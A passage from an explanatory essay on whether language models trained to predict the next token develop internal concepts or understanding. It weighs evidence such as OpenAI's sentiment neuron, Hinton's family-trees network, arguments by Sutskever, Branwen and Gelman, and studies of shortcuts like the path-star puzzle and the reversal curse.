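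The network was trained without labels showing which reviews were favourable. To find out whether its summary contained that information, the researchers trained a probe to tell positive texts from negative ones, using the values of the 4,096 units at the end of each text. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test made of sentences from film reviews, the probe was right 91.8% of the time. The previous best, a combination of 30 models built for the task, was right 90.2% of the time. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the probe matched that combination after 232 labelled examples, compared with the 6,920 that the combination used.

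The probe was trained to use as few units as possible, and the researchers noticed that it relied mostly on one. They tested that unit alone, with a cut-off value, on a larger set of IMDB film reviews. The table compares it with the full set of units and with classifiers that use labelled reviews and counts of short word sequences.

| Test | One unit | All 4,096 units | Classifier on word-sequence counts |
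|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | not reported | 91.8% | not reported |
| IMDB film reviews | 92.3% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | not reported | 95.2% | 95.6% |

The network stored almost all its information about sentiment in a single number, which the researchers could track as the network read. The number changed sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", and it also changed at the ends of phrases. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, though "in the film" is neutral by itself.

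They also had the network write reviews by repeatedly choosing a likely next character, while they overwrote the unit with a fixed value at every step. With the unit fixed at the positive end, the network wrote things like "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative end it wrote complaints about wasted money and broken products. The negative reviews sometimes contained a cheerful sentence, perhaps because five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training data.

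In their announcement, the OpenAI team wrote that they were "very surprised" that predicting characters had led to "discovering the concept of sentiment". They had chosen product reviews because they wanted a good representation of sentiment, but they had not expected it to be so easy to find. Radford and colleagues call the reason an open question. Their best guess is that sentiment helps a lot in predicting reviews. For example, "broke" is more likely to follow "the handle" when the reviewer is plainly angry. They also suspected that the network's design contributed, because it updates each unit separately and may therefore favour storing a property in one place.

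This is good evidence for an internal feature by the standards set out earlier. The unit passes both a probe test and an intervention test, and it works on film reviews although the training text was about products. The accuracy scores are weaker evidence, since counting word sequences does about as well on IMDB and slightly better on Yelp. A unit that only tallied pleasant and unpleasant words might score nearly as high. The sentence about the film suggests that the unit does more than this, but it is a single example. The evidence for steering is a handful of printed samples, with no count of how often it worked and no comparison with overwriting other units.

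The network also learned little outside its subject. It did badly at judging how closely two picture captions were related in meaning, which Radford and colleagues attributed to its being trained only on reviews. So the experiment shows that prediction produced a concept in one network trained on one kind of text. The team wrote that they believed the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next, but at the time this was a guess.

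### Hofstadter's two judgements

Nine months later Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist best known for the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, argued the opposite view in *The Atlantic*. His article, *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), is about the neural version of the system, as he knew. One of his tests described a house where everything comes in pairs, "his car and her car, his towels and her towels". In French the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, so Google's program translated both cars as *sa voiture*, which doesn't show whose car is whose. Hofstadter then wrote a French version that did specify the owners, and the program translated it back into English as "his own car and his own car".

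Hofstadter concluded that the program's statistics "merely relate words to other words, not to ideas". A friend suggested that a database a million or a billion times larger might fix the problem, but Hofstadter thought that more data would not supply the missing ideas. He believed that machines could understand language in principle, but that this was extremely far away.

Hofstadter's examples are good evidence that the program handled those sentences badly. He also argued that nobody was even trying to create internal structures that could be called ideas. That was roughly true of the designers, but the structures could still have been present. A unit for sentiment formed without anyone trying to create one. Hofstadter assumed, as Wright had in 1983, that a machine will have concepts only if somebody sets out to give it some.

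By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind. In an interview with Amy Jo Kim, *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), he said he had been thinking about whether a program's words have meaning since the 1960s, when he wrote one that produced random sentences. He decided that its words had no meaning because they didn't correspond to anything in the world. He thought symbols acquire meaning when they correspond to real things coherently and consistently over a long time. He said systems such as ChatGPT now did this to a great extent, so "I have to start assigning meaning to the symbols that they're using". He argued that meaning implied ideas, which in turn implied thinking. He still ran into nonsense, such as ChatGPT's supposed proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (4 is a counterexample). But he had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, and he described the collapse of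 that belief as traumatic.

People who hold that meaning requires contact with the world outside text would reject Hofstadter's test. The test also relies on output. In 2018 he inferred from a Google system's bad translations that it had no ideas, and in 2023 he inferred from ChatGPT's sensible answers that it had some. He had no new evidence about internal features either time. The Google system had also learned from translated sentences, while ChatGPT had been through post-training, so comparing them can't show what predicting ordinary text does on its own.

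### What researchers told two surveys

In May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on language processing. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a generative model that learns from nothing but text could, with enough data and computing power, come to understand language in a "non-trivial sense".

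The survey had 480 respondents, but the published figures cover only the 327 who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that condition. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. Americans were heavily overrepresented compared with the membership of the field's main association, so a more balanced sample might well have produced a majority who disagreed. The survey asked respondents to use whichever definition of "understand" they preferred. Agreement rose to 67% when the question was about models that could also learn from images and other non-text data, so a fair number of the doubters had doubts about text-only models in particular.

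In the same survey by Michael and colleagues, only 17% of respondents thought that larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would think so, the largest such error in the survey. Half of respondents also expected explicit representations of linguistic structure to be necessary for some important problems. The older view that people would have to build in some of the structure was therefore still respectable in 2022.

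*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey completed by 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 29% agreed that current systems based on large language models are intelligent. Respondents most often named generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as marks of intelligence, and more than half said that current systems lacked each of these.

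The two surveys asked different questions of different populations, so their results do not show a fall from 51% to 29%. The 2022 item asked whether some future model could understand language, given enough resources, and a person could agree while thinking that every existing model understood nothing. The 2025 question was about intelligence rather than understanding, and about systems that people were already using, most of which had been through post-training. Neither survey asked whether prediction produces internal concepts, and someone could accept that a network has a unit for sentiment and still answer no to both.

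### Surprise at abilities and surprise at internal concepts

People who say that language models surprised them are often talking about what the models can do. At the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker agreed with Hinton that people had underestimated these models and what they imply for the study of human thought, according to Infobae's *Geoffrey Hinton advierte sobre el futuro* (2026). Pinker added that the models' usefulness would depend on correct answers that people can check. On the same panel, Hinton named Chomsky as someone who had not revised his views enough in light of the evidence. As Infobae reports it, Pinker's concession is about capabilities and doesn't commit him to any particular view of what happens inside a network.

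Wright was also reacting to what the models could do. He cites tests of whether a model can work out what other people believe, on which GPT-3 answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 95%. From results like these and his own conversations with ChatGPT, he concluded that the models must contain something that corresponds to concepts. He may be right, but he inferred this from the models' behaviour, and a sceptic can reply that shortcuts would produce the same answers.

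In 2017, the OpenAI team was trying to build a good sentiment classifier and was surprised to find the concept of sentiment in a single unit. Hinton, by contrast, had already credited translation systems with thoughts in 2018. According to Wright's account in Nonzero, he was surprised by how powerful the later models were.

Some people had less reason to be surprised. Harris had argued in 1968 that regularities in text reveal the structure of a language. Collobert and colleagues expected models to learn syntax and meaning from unlabelled text, though with a training criterion other than next-word prediction. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter launched a prize in 2006 for compressing Wikipedia text, on the theory that compressing it well requires intelligence. Hofstadter's unnamed friend was more accurate than Hofstadter about what more data would do.

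Few of these people wrote down a checkable forecast. Hofstadter did, and the part about more data now looks wrong. Branwen's essay on scaling explicitly describes what larger models would learn, but it appeared in 2020, after GPT-3. Even Radford and colleagues wrote only that it was "not immediately clear" whether predicting characters could lead to high-level representations, and that was in the paper that reported the result. Much of the other evidence is recollection, though Wright could reread what he had written in 1984. Most people who remember being surprised probably never had a definite expectation about what a next-token predictor would contain, because before about 2017 there was little reason to ask.

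## The case that good prediction requires understanding

Geoffrey Hinton looked for concepts inside a small predictive network three decades before OpenAI came across its sentiment unit. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained the network to complete facts about two families and then examined what its units responded to. According to R&D World, he later told the Ai4 conference that he had meant this "little language model" as a theory of how people learn what words mean, not as a technology for handling language. His view that today's models understand what they read builds on that theory.

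### Two family trees

One family was English and the other Italian. Each had 12 members, and the two trees had the same shape. For example, Colin is the son of Victoria and James, and Alfonso, who has Colin's place in the Italian tree, is the son of Lucia and Marco. The network's task was to answer questions of the form "Colin has-aunt …?" about 12 relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew. The trees yield 104 of these questions, some with more than one right answer.

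The network had one input unit for each person and one for each relationship, so its input contained no information about what people had in common. The input for Colin was as different from the input for his sister as from the input for an Italian grandfather. The 24 person units connected to just six units, and the 12 relationship units to another six. Both groups of six fed a central layer of 12 units, which fed six more, which fed 24 output units, one for each possible answer.

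Hinton trained the network on 100 of the questions, going through them 1,500 times, and then looked at the six units that encoded the first person. One distinguished English people from Italians. Another tracked generation, with an intermediate value for the middle one, and a third tracked the branch of the family. Most of the six did not depend on nationality, so Colin and Alfonso had similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other.

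With these features, the network can find an answer in only a few steps. Colin is English and belongs to the youngest generation, and an aunt is a woman one generation up. The answer must therefore be an English woman of the middle generation, which leaves Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer. The network then only has to rule out Victoria, Colin's mother. The same steps work for Alfonso.

None of the six units encoded the person's sex. Hinton's explanation was that each of the 12 relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds nothing. If he had included "spouse", the first person's sex would have mattered. So the network learned only the distinctions that helped with its particular predictions, which left out one as obvious as sex.

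Hinton trained the network twice from different random starting points and tested it on the four questions he had held back. It got all four right the first time and three the second, with 24 people to choose from. Simple associations would have misled it, because the person in each test question had appeared in training with other people but never with the right answer.

Eight answers are not much evidence. Varona-Moya and Cobos (2012), in *Analogical Inferences in the Family Trees Task*, objected that some test questions were unsuitable and that Hinton had no control condition to show that the network reasoned from one family to the other. Their better-controlled version supported his conclusion more strongly than his own test had.

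The layer sizes imply 576 connections between units for 100 training questions, so a shortage of connections alone probably didn't force the network to learn these features instead of giving each person an arbitrary code. Hinton also shrank every connection by 0.2% after each training step, which penalised connections that contributed little. He wrote that he knew of no general theory of how a network should generalise from examples, and could only show that this one did so sensibly in particular cases. The experiment is evidence that a network tends to learn such features, rather than that it has to, and it comes from a tiny world where every sentence is true and has the same form.

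### Hinton's claim and Sutskever's detective novel

Hinton later used the family trees to introduce students to language models. His lecture slides with Srivastava and Swersky, *Learning to predict the next word*, go from the family trees to networks that predict words in ordinary text. The three concede that words can be predicted "quite well without full understanding".

Hinton's better-known claim is about predicting much better than that. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), he replies to people who dismiss language models as glorified autocomplete. He says that to be really good at predicting the next word, you have to understand what is being said, and "that's the only way". He concludes that training a model to predict very well is "actually forcing it to understand". In a radio interview that month, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he added that choosing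 the next word while writing draws on more or less everything you have ever learned.

Hinton was impressed by ChatGPT's explanation of a joke. He wrote that Fox News is "an oxy moron", and ChatGPT took this to mean that Fox News was fake news. After he pointed out the space before "moron", it explained that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. The explanation is impressive, but ChatGPT needed a hint to reach it and was not a base model.

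Ilya Sutskever, who worked on the sentiment neuron, gave the best-known illustration of the argument in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. He imagines a model that has read a mystery novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit. A very good predictor would narrow the next word down to the names of two or three suspects, and Sutskever thinks it could do so only by going deep into the meaning of the novel. He calls this an "intuitive argument".

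He told the story again in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He described text as "a projection of the world" and said that a more accurate predictor has a more detailed picture of the world behind the text. He also linked prediction to compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in roughly as many bits as the model's total loss on it, so better predictions produce smaller files. He thinks that compressing text really well means extracting all the hidden secrets in it, and he counts the sentiment neuron as early support.

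The culprit's name makes the example persuasive, but it has almost no effect on the model's average loss. With six equally likely suspects, the name adds log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, to the total loss. Narrowing the suspects to two reduces that to one bit, and solving the crime reduces it to zero. In a novel of 500,000 characters, solving the crime lowers the average loss by about 0.000005 bits per character. Following the plot would also help the model predict many other words, such as what a guilty suspect says under questioning, so the total benefit is larger.

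### What the model learns as its loss falls

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes what a model learns at each stage of training, with rough figures for the loss in bits per character.

| What the model has learned | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so every byte is equally likely | 8 |
| How often each letter and the space occur | 5 |
| Which words exist, punctuation, plurals | 3–4 |
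| Which words turn up together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" | under 3 |
| Enough word order for sentences to begin to make sense | 2 |
| Consistent pronouns and genres, and text that sounds human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| Human performance, for comparison | 0.7 |

A model improves quickly at first because every character gives evidence about letter frequencies. Each later improvement of a tenth of a bit takes longer. The last mistakes are ones like predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, or calling somebody dead ten sentences after saying that they are alive. Branwen concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

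The order is plausible, but you can't tell from the figures what a given model has learned. Collobert and colleagues cited 1.46 bits per character for a counting model. That is in the range where Branwen expects consistent pronouns and a sense of genre, which nobody would credit to a table of counts. Loss varies with the text, and the same loss can also come from different mixtures of skills.

Branwen argued that if a model got below 0.7, the figure for human performance, and wrote text that nobody could tell from a person's, it would be hard to deny that it understood everything. The best model tested in August 2026 averaged 0.48 bits per byte on web pages. Nobody has measured how well people predict those pages, so we don't know whether the model does better.

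Branwen also thinks the last bits are the most valuable. Almost everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it, and people differ mainly in rare, hard choices, where one bad decision in millions can ruin a life. On this view, small improvements in prediction matter a lot if they come on the hard words. Some improvements do come there, but others come from memorising more text, such as the gain from adding Infini-gram's lookup to a neural network.

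### The price of a pronoun

Branwen illustrates a small but important error with a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Suppose a model can't connect names with pronouns and gives "he" and "she" a probability of one half each. Its loss on that word is one bit higher than that of a model that is certain of "she". Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once.

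If such a choice comes up once per 100 characters, guessing adds 0.01 bits per character to the loss. Rarer choices add less, but they still come up many times in a large training set. The last column of this table assumes a trillion tokens of 4.79 characters each.

| One coin-flip choice in every | Added loss per character | Occurrences in a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | 0.01 bits | 48 billion |
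| 10,000 characters | 0.0001 bits | 480 million |
| 1,000,000 characters | 0.000001 bits | 4.8 million |

Collobert and colleagues worried that a fraction of a bit is too little to learn from, and these numbers partly address that worry. Gradient descent uses the loss at each position, and the loss at the pronoun is a full bit, even though it is a small share of the average. If the choice comes up hundreds of millions of times in training, the network gets that many corrections. But these compete with the corrections for everything else, because they all change the same parameters.

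But the same numbers make it hard to infer a skill from a low loss. The best model of August 2026 was about 0.02 bits per byte above its estimated floor. A model that close to the floor could still be guessing at one pronoun in every 100 characters, since guessing would add only 0.01 bits per byte to its loss. Finding out whether a model understands pronouns therefore requires a separate test.

### A table or a rule

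Branwen argues that a model that predicted all these words by storing the answers would need too much room once the cases were varied enough. For example, a table for adding any two numbers from 0 to 999 needs 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, entries. The method children learn needs only 10 × 10 × 2, or 200, entries, which give the sum of any two digits with or without a carried one. It uses the same 200 entries for every column, plus a procedure for moving left and carrying.

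| Digits in each number | Entries in a full table | Entries for column addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| 6 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 200 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 200 |

For single digits, the table is smaller than the rule, which fits Branwen's view that networks memorise first. For long numbers, only the rule is feasible. Three-digit numbers fall in between. At one parameter per entry, the three-digit table would take up less than a thousandth of one percent of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, while the six-digit table would need more than five times as many parameters as GPT-3 has.

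So missing examples, rather than lack of space, better explain why a large network would learn a rule for three-digit sums. A table can contain only the sums that appeared in the training text, and new text keeps including others. A network trained mostly on fresh text lowers its loss on those others only if it has some method that covers them. The method need not be the one taught in school, and a network that was trained only on sums like 2 + 2 wouldn't need one.

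### Testing the premises

Hinton, Sutskever and Branwen never set the argument out step by step. Put together, their versions need something like these premises:

1. Some words in human text depend on the facts it describes, such as who committed the crime, and a predictor with no information about those facts will predict these words worse.
2. A loss close enough to the floor leaves no room for doing badly on such words.
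3. A network of feasible size can predict them well only by representing the facts and working from them.
4. Training on the text that exists brings networks close enough to the floor.
5. A network that represents the facts and works from them understands the text.

If all five hold, training for very good prediction produces understanding.

Some words plainly depend on facts (premise 1), such as the culprit's name or the answer to a sum. The claim that low loss leaves no room for failure (premise 2) holds for common kinds of word but is weak for rare ones, as the pronoun figures show. Because loss is an average, a model at any loss above the floor can completely lack a skill that is needed rarely enough.

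The main disagreement is over premise 3, the claim that a network must represent the facts. The statistician Andrew Gelman disputes it from his own experience in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*. In research meetings, he writes, he often works like a well-trained chatbot. Somebody describes a problem, it reminds him of another one, and he replies with a suggestion or a story. This is often useful, and he can do it with only a shallow understanding of the problem. Occasionally he gets stuck or has a new idea, and has to stop and reason carefully. He compares these two ways of thinking to jogging and running. Since he does a lot of fluent talking without much understanding, he doesn't accept that being good at it requires understanding.

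Gelman allows that a chatbot might count as intelligent. He thinks Hinton's mistake is about people, and suggests that Hinton may concentrate so consistently that he doesn't recognise shallow thinking as different from concentrated thinking.

His colleague Bob Carpenter replied in the comments that even in an ordinary conversation, you have to keep track of who did what to whom, and in what order. Otherwise you couldn't use pronouns or give sensible answers. Carpenter said people usually call whatever does this tracking a model of the world. He also cited Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who thought that with practice, people turn chains of reasoning into quick associations. On that view, Gelman's free association would rest on years of careful statistical work.

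I think Gelman is right about good prediction, and Hinton concedes as much in his slides. But conversation is an easier test than next-token prediction. Gelman's colleagues will accept any of a hundred relevant stories, while a language model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the words somebody wrote. Some of those words come from people who reasoned before writing. A model that can only associate should predict those passages less well, unless the result of the reasoning has left other traces in the text. The main question is therefore how well a model can predict by association alone, and neither Gelman nor Hinton gives a figure.

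Another commenter asked how Hinton knows that understanding is "the only way". One could instead start from the premise that ChatGPT doesn't understand, observe that it predicts very well, and conclude that good prediction doesn't require understanding. Hinton's short version can't rule this out because it contains no argument for premise 3. Branwen's argument about memory does support that premise, but it only rules out storing every case. There may be simple rules of thumb that are neither a full table nor a representation of the facts.

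Branwen's main doubt was whether training gets close enough to the floor (premise 4). *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the argument "logically impeccable" but compares it to a magic trick, because many methods that work in theory would need a computer larger than the universe. Models might have needed more text than exists, or a different kind of network, to learn to reason, or they might have kept absorbing literal facts without learning anything deeper. GPT-3's abilities persuaded Branwen that these obstacles were not serious, though Branwen knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction of when those abilities would appear. Networks have since become far better, which makes Branwen's doubt look much weaker, but their abilities don't show how they produce their predictions.

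The step from representing facts to understanding (premise 5) depends partly on how one defines understanding. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, the host suggested to Sutskever that prediction turns understanding into something one can measure and improve. Sutskever agreed, having just called understanding "a bit of a nebulous concept". This is a sensible approach for a research programme, but if "understanding" means good prediction, the claim that good prediction requires understanding is true by definition and is no evidence about what happens inside a network. Hinton was more careful in 1986. He noted that instead of saying a unit means "old", one can list the people for whom it is active, which avoids "awkward questions" about whether the network really understands what "old" means.

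### Whether human writing sets a limit

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put to Sutskever the objection that predicting text written by people might never require more understanding than people have. Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced the text, including its writers' thoughts and feelings. He argued that a model that had learned this from ordinary people could then work out what somebody with far greater insight would do, even if no such person exists. That may be right, but next-token training can't check it directly, because the text contains no such person's words to compare with the model's guess.

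Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, makes a more solid argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list of numbers that are each the product of two primes, with each number followed by its primes. Whoever made the list could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but a model predicting the text sees 8,633 first and has to work out that 89 comes next. For large primes, this is far harder than multiplying. A model also has to predict immediately lines that a writer may have spent an hour on. The difficulty of predicting a text therefore has no fixed relation to its author's ability.

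Yudkowsky is answering people who say that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than that text, and his argument works against them. It is much weaker evidence of what a model will learn. One critic commented on Yudkowsky's post that the behavior the loss function favors "tells you very little about what the system will do". Another pointed out that a perfect predictor would have to break common forms of encryption, which is a reason to doubt that any real network will get near perfection.

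What a predictor writes can also differ from what it has worked out. Suppose a base model had inferred a cure for Alzheimer's disease from the medical literature. Given the words "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", it should still predict what people write there, usually that there isn't one yet or the name of some quack remedy, rather than the real cure. A cleverly worded prompt helps only if the right answer would be likely to follow it in some kind of existing text.

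A better predictor isn't always a more truthful one. At first, prediction and truthfulness improve together, because most sums on the internet are right and a model that learns to add will predict them better. After that, part of the remaining improvement comes from learning which writers make which mistakes. An ideal predictor of schoolchildren's homework would give some probability to 7 × 8 = 54. To do that well, it might need both the concept of multiplication and a concept of how children get it wrong. This limits what one can learn from a base model's answers, but it doesn't count against the claim that prediction leads to concepts, since predicting people's errors takes, if anything, more concepts.

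Text may also be consistent with several explanations. A scientist who can't choose between two hypotheses can run an experiment, but a model in pretraining has only the text it is given. If two explanations of people's behavior predict the same sentences, even perfect prediction gives no reason to prefer the true one.

### The training task and what it produces

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that the process that shaped a system is different from the way the system works. He says people often confuse the two when they infer that a system trained to predict tokens can contain only statistics about tokens. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction.

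Alexander then makes a closer comparison, between language models and the human brain. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting what the senses will deliver next and adjusting itself when it is wrong. In this view, a child learns to add partly because adding helps it predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If the theory is right, people also learn by predicting what comes next, and nobody concludes that they don't understand arithmetic. The theory is still open to dispute, but the point about evolution doesn't depend on it.

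His concrete example comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how their model Claude predicts line breaks. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude represents the quantities involved as positions along curves, shaped like helices in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. It does this instead of relying on how often a break follows a particular word. Training produced this method, without anyone designing it, because it helped with the prediction.

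Tracking numbers along a curve to place line breaks is much simpler than understanding a detective novel, and Alexander says only that the inside of a model "probably" looks like a world model in the abstract. His argument does show that the word "just" is unwarranted in "just a next-token predictor", but it also counts against Hinton's inference from the task to understanding. Google's 2007 system also predicted the next word, and it was a table of n-gram counts. Knowing what a network was trained to do therefore doesn't settle whether it contains a table, some rules of thumb or a model of the world.

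## The case that shortcuts are enough to predict well

Rules of thumb are the strongest alternative to a model of the world, because a large network can store an enormous number of them. They may be enough to predict well because most tokens are easy, and mistakes on the rare, hard ones barely raise the average loss. Even Infini-gram's lookup, which uses no rules, predicted nearly half of all tokens correctly.

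Training also tends to find simple rules first, as Branwen says. Once a simple rule handles most cases, the network can learn the more complex rule that works in all of them only from the exceptions. On this view, a network could get close to the lowest possible prediction error with a huge number of shortcuts, while representing few of the facts behind the text.

A shortcut and the rule it replaces give the same predictions in common cases, so critics test models on uncommon ones.

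### A path-finding puzzle

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a puzzle in which a shortcut stops a model from learning the rule. Several paths lead out from a central node and never meet. The model reads a shuffled list of all the connections, then the start (always the centre) and the goal (the end of one path). It has to write out the path between them.

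If the paths are 7→31→4→58 and 7→90→26→45 and the goal is 45, the answer is 7, 90, 26, 45. An easy way to find it is to look up which node leads to 45, then which node leads to that one, and so on back to 7.

But during training, the model has the correct earlier nodes in its context. To predict 26, it only needs to find the connection that starts with 90, and to predict 45, the one that starts with 26. This shortcut doesn't use the goal, and it fails only at the first step, because 7 leads to both 31 and 90.

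You might expect the first step to teach the model the real method, since no shortcut predicts it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that by then the method is too hard to learn. The later nodes could have taught the model to work backwards one link at a time, but it already predicts them well, so they no longer produce useful corrections. The first node gives no partial credit, because one wrong lookup anywhere in the chain leads to the wrong answer. With 10 candidate operations for each of four lookups, only one combination in 10,000 would lower the loss. (The search is much easier if the model happens to reuse one operation for every link.)

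They trained several networks on 200,000 puzzles of each shape and tested them on new puzzles of the same shape. These are the percentages that GPT-2 Large solved, after earlier pretraining on ordinary text:

| Paths | Nodes per path, with the start | Random choice of path | Ordinary training | Whole answer predicted at once | Answer written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
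| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, the model did no better than choosing a path at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, it followed the path from that node to the end more than 99% of the time on every shape except the one with 20 paths, whether or not the path led to the goal.

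When the model had to predict the whole answer at once, it got placeholder tokens instead of the correct earlier nodes, which removed the shortcut. It then solved nearly every puzzle on three of the five shapes. On one of those shapes, the researchers tracked its progress and found that it learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it was working backwards. The method failed completely on the other two shapes, and the smaller networks using it failed almost everywhere.

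Guessing the first step adds little to the average loss, about 0.05 bits per token on the 20-node paths, but the lowest possible loss here is zero, and a model can reach it only by finding the right path. The trained networks predicted that first step badly. The experiment is therefore evidence against the premise that training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss, but not against the claim that a model at that loss would need the rule. Writing the answer backwards is also next-token prediction, and it worked on every graph shape, so the failure comes from combining the objective with an unhelpful order of text.

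In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund replied that networks can learn the task even when they receive the correct earlier nodes. A follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), gives several ways to do this. Frydenlund attributes the difficulty to excess help during training and to the puzzle's minimal design, which offers no smaller problems to learn first.

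*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reproduced the original failure in small networks and again found that predicting several tokens ahead can fix it. The benefit is smaller on Blocksworld, a standard planning test about stacking blocks. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), ordinary next-token training reached 46% accuracy with the least data and 78% with the most. The best multi-token versions reached 53% and 86%, so extra data helped far more than multi-token prediction did.

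*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that some large models, including DeepSeek-V3, already use multi-token prediction. But *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several such objectives made models worse at predicting the next token. Models trained with that paper's own method, which has the network predict its next internal representation, solved nearly all the path puzzles.

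Training a model to predict further ahead can also create new shortcuts. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link A→D, which does not exist in either route.

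Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with novels. A model can use the earlier chapters to predict how a plot resolves, so it may never learn that the author planned the resolution first. They haven't tested this, and they say it is unclear whether their result extends to ordinary text.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested whether training on next-word prediction affects how language models perform on tasks that seem unrelated to it. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, even if the task has only one correct answer.

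One task was decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

Familiar tasks also went better than unfamiliar ones. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Ciphers that shift each letter 13 places in the alphabet are over 100 times more common online than those that shift them 12. When given a message encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

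That answer is clearly a guess at a plausible sentence. But a model that only guessed plausible sentences would almost never get an improbable one right, so a score of 13% means GPT-4 could decode letters to some extent. It seems to have combined an unreliable rule with strong expectations about English, much as people do when they read bad handwriting. This method is worse than applying the rule properly, but it still uses the rule.

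The group then tested o1, an OpenAI model with extra training in reasoning, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). It was much better at unusual tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

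Both GPT-4 and o1 had gone through post-training, so these scores don't isolate what the models learned from prediction. The improvement in o1 does show that much of the original failure was not a fixed limit of models that start out as next-token predictors. The group tested a version of o1 from September 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how strong the effect is in today's best models.

### Facts that work in only one direction

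Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." They gave it 30 paraphrases of each fact, always with the description before the name. The model was right 96.7% of the time when asked for the name, as in "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?", but 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. When they instead trained it on facts with the name first, then gave it the description and asked for the name, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

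A similar gap appears with real facts. In tests by Berglund and colleagues, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Llama-1 base models had the same weakness, so post-training is not the cause.

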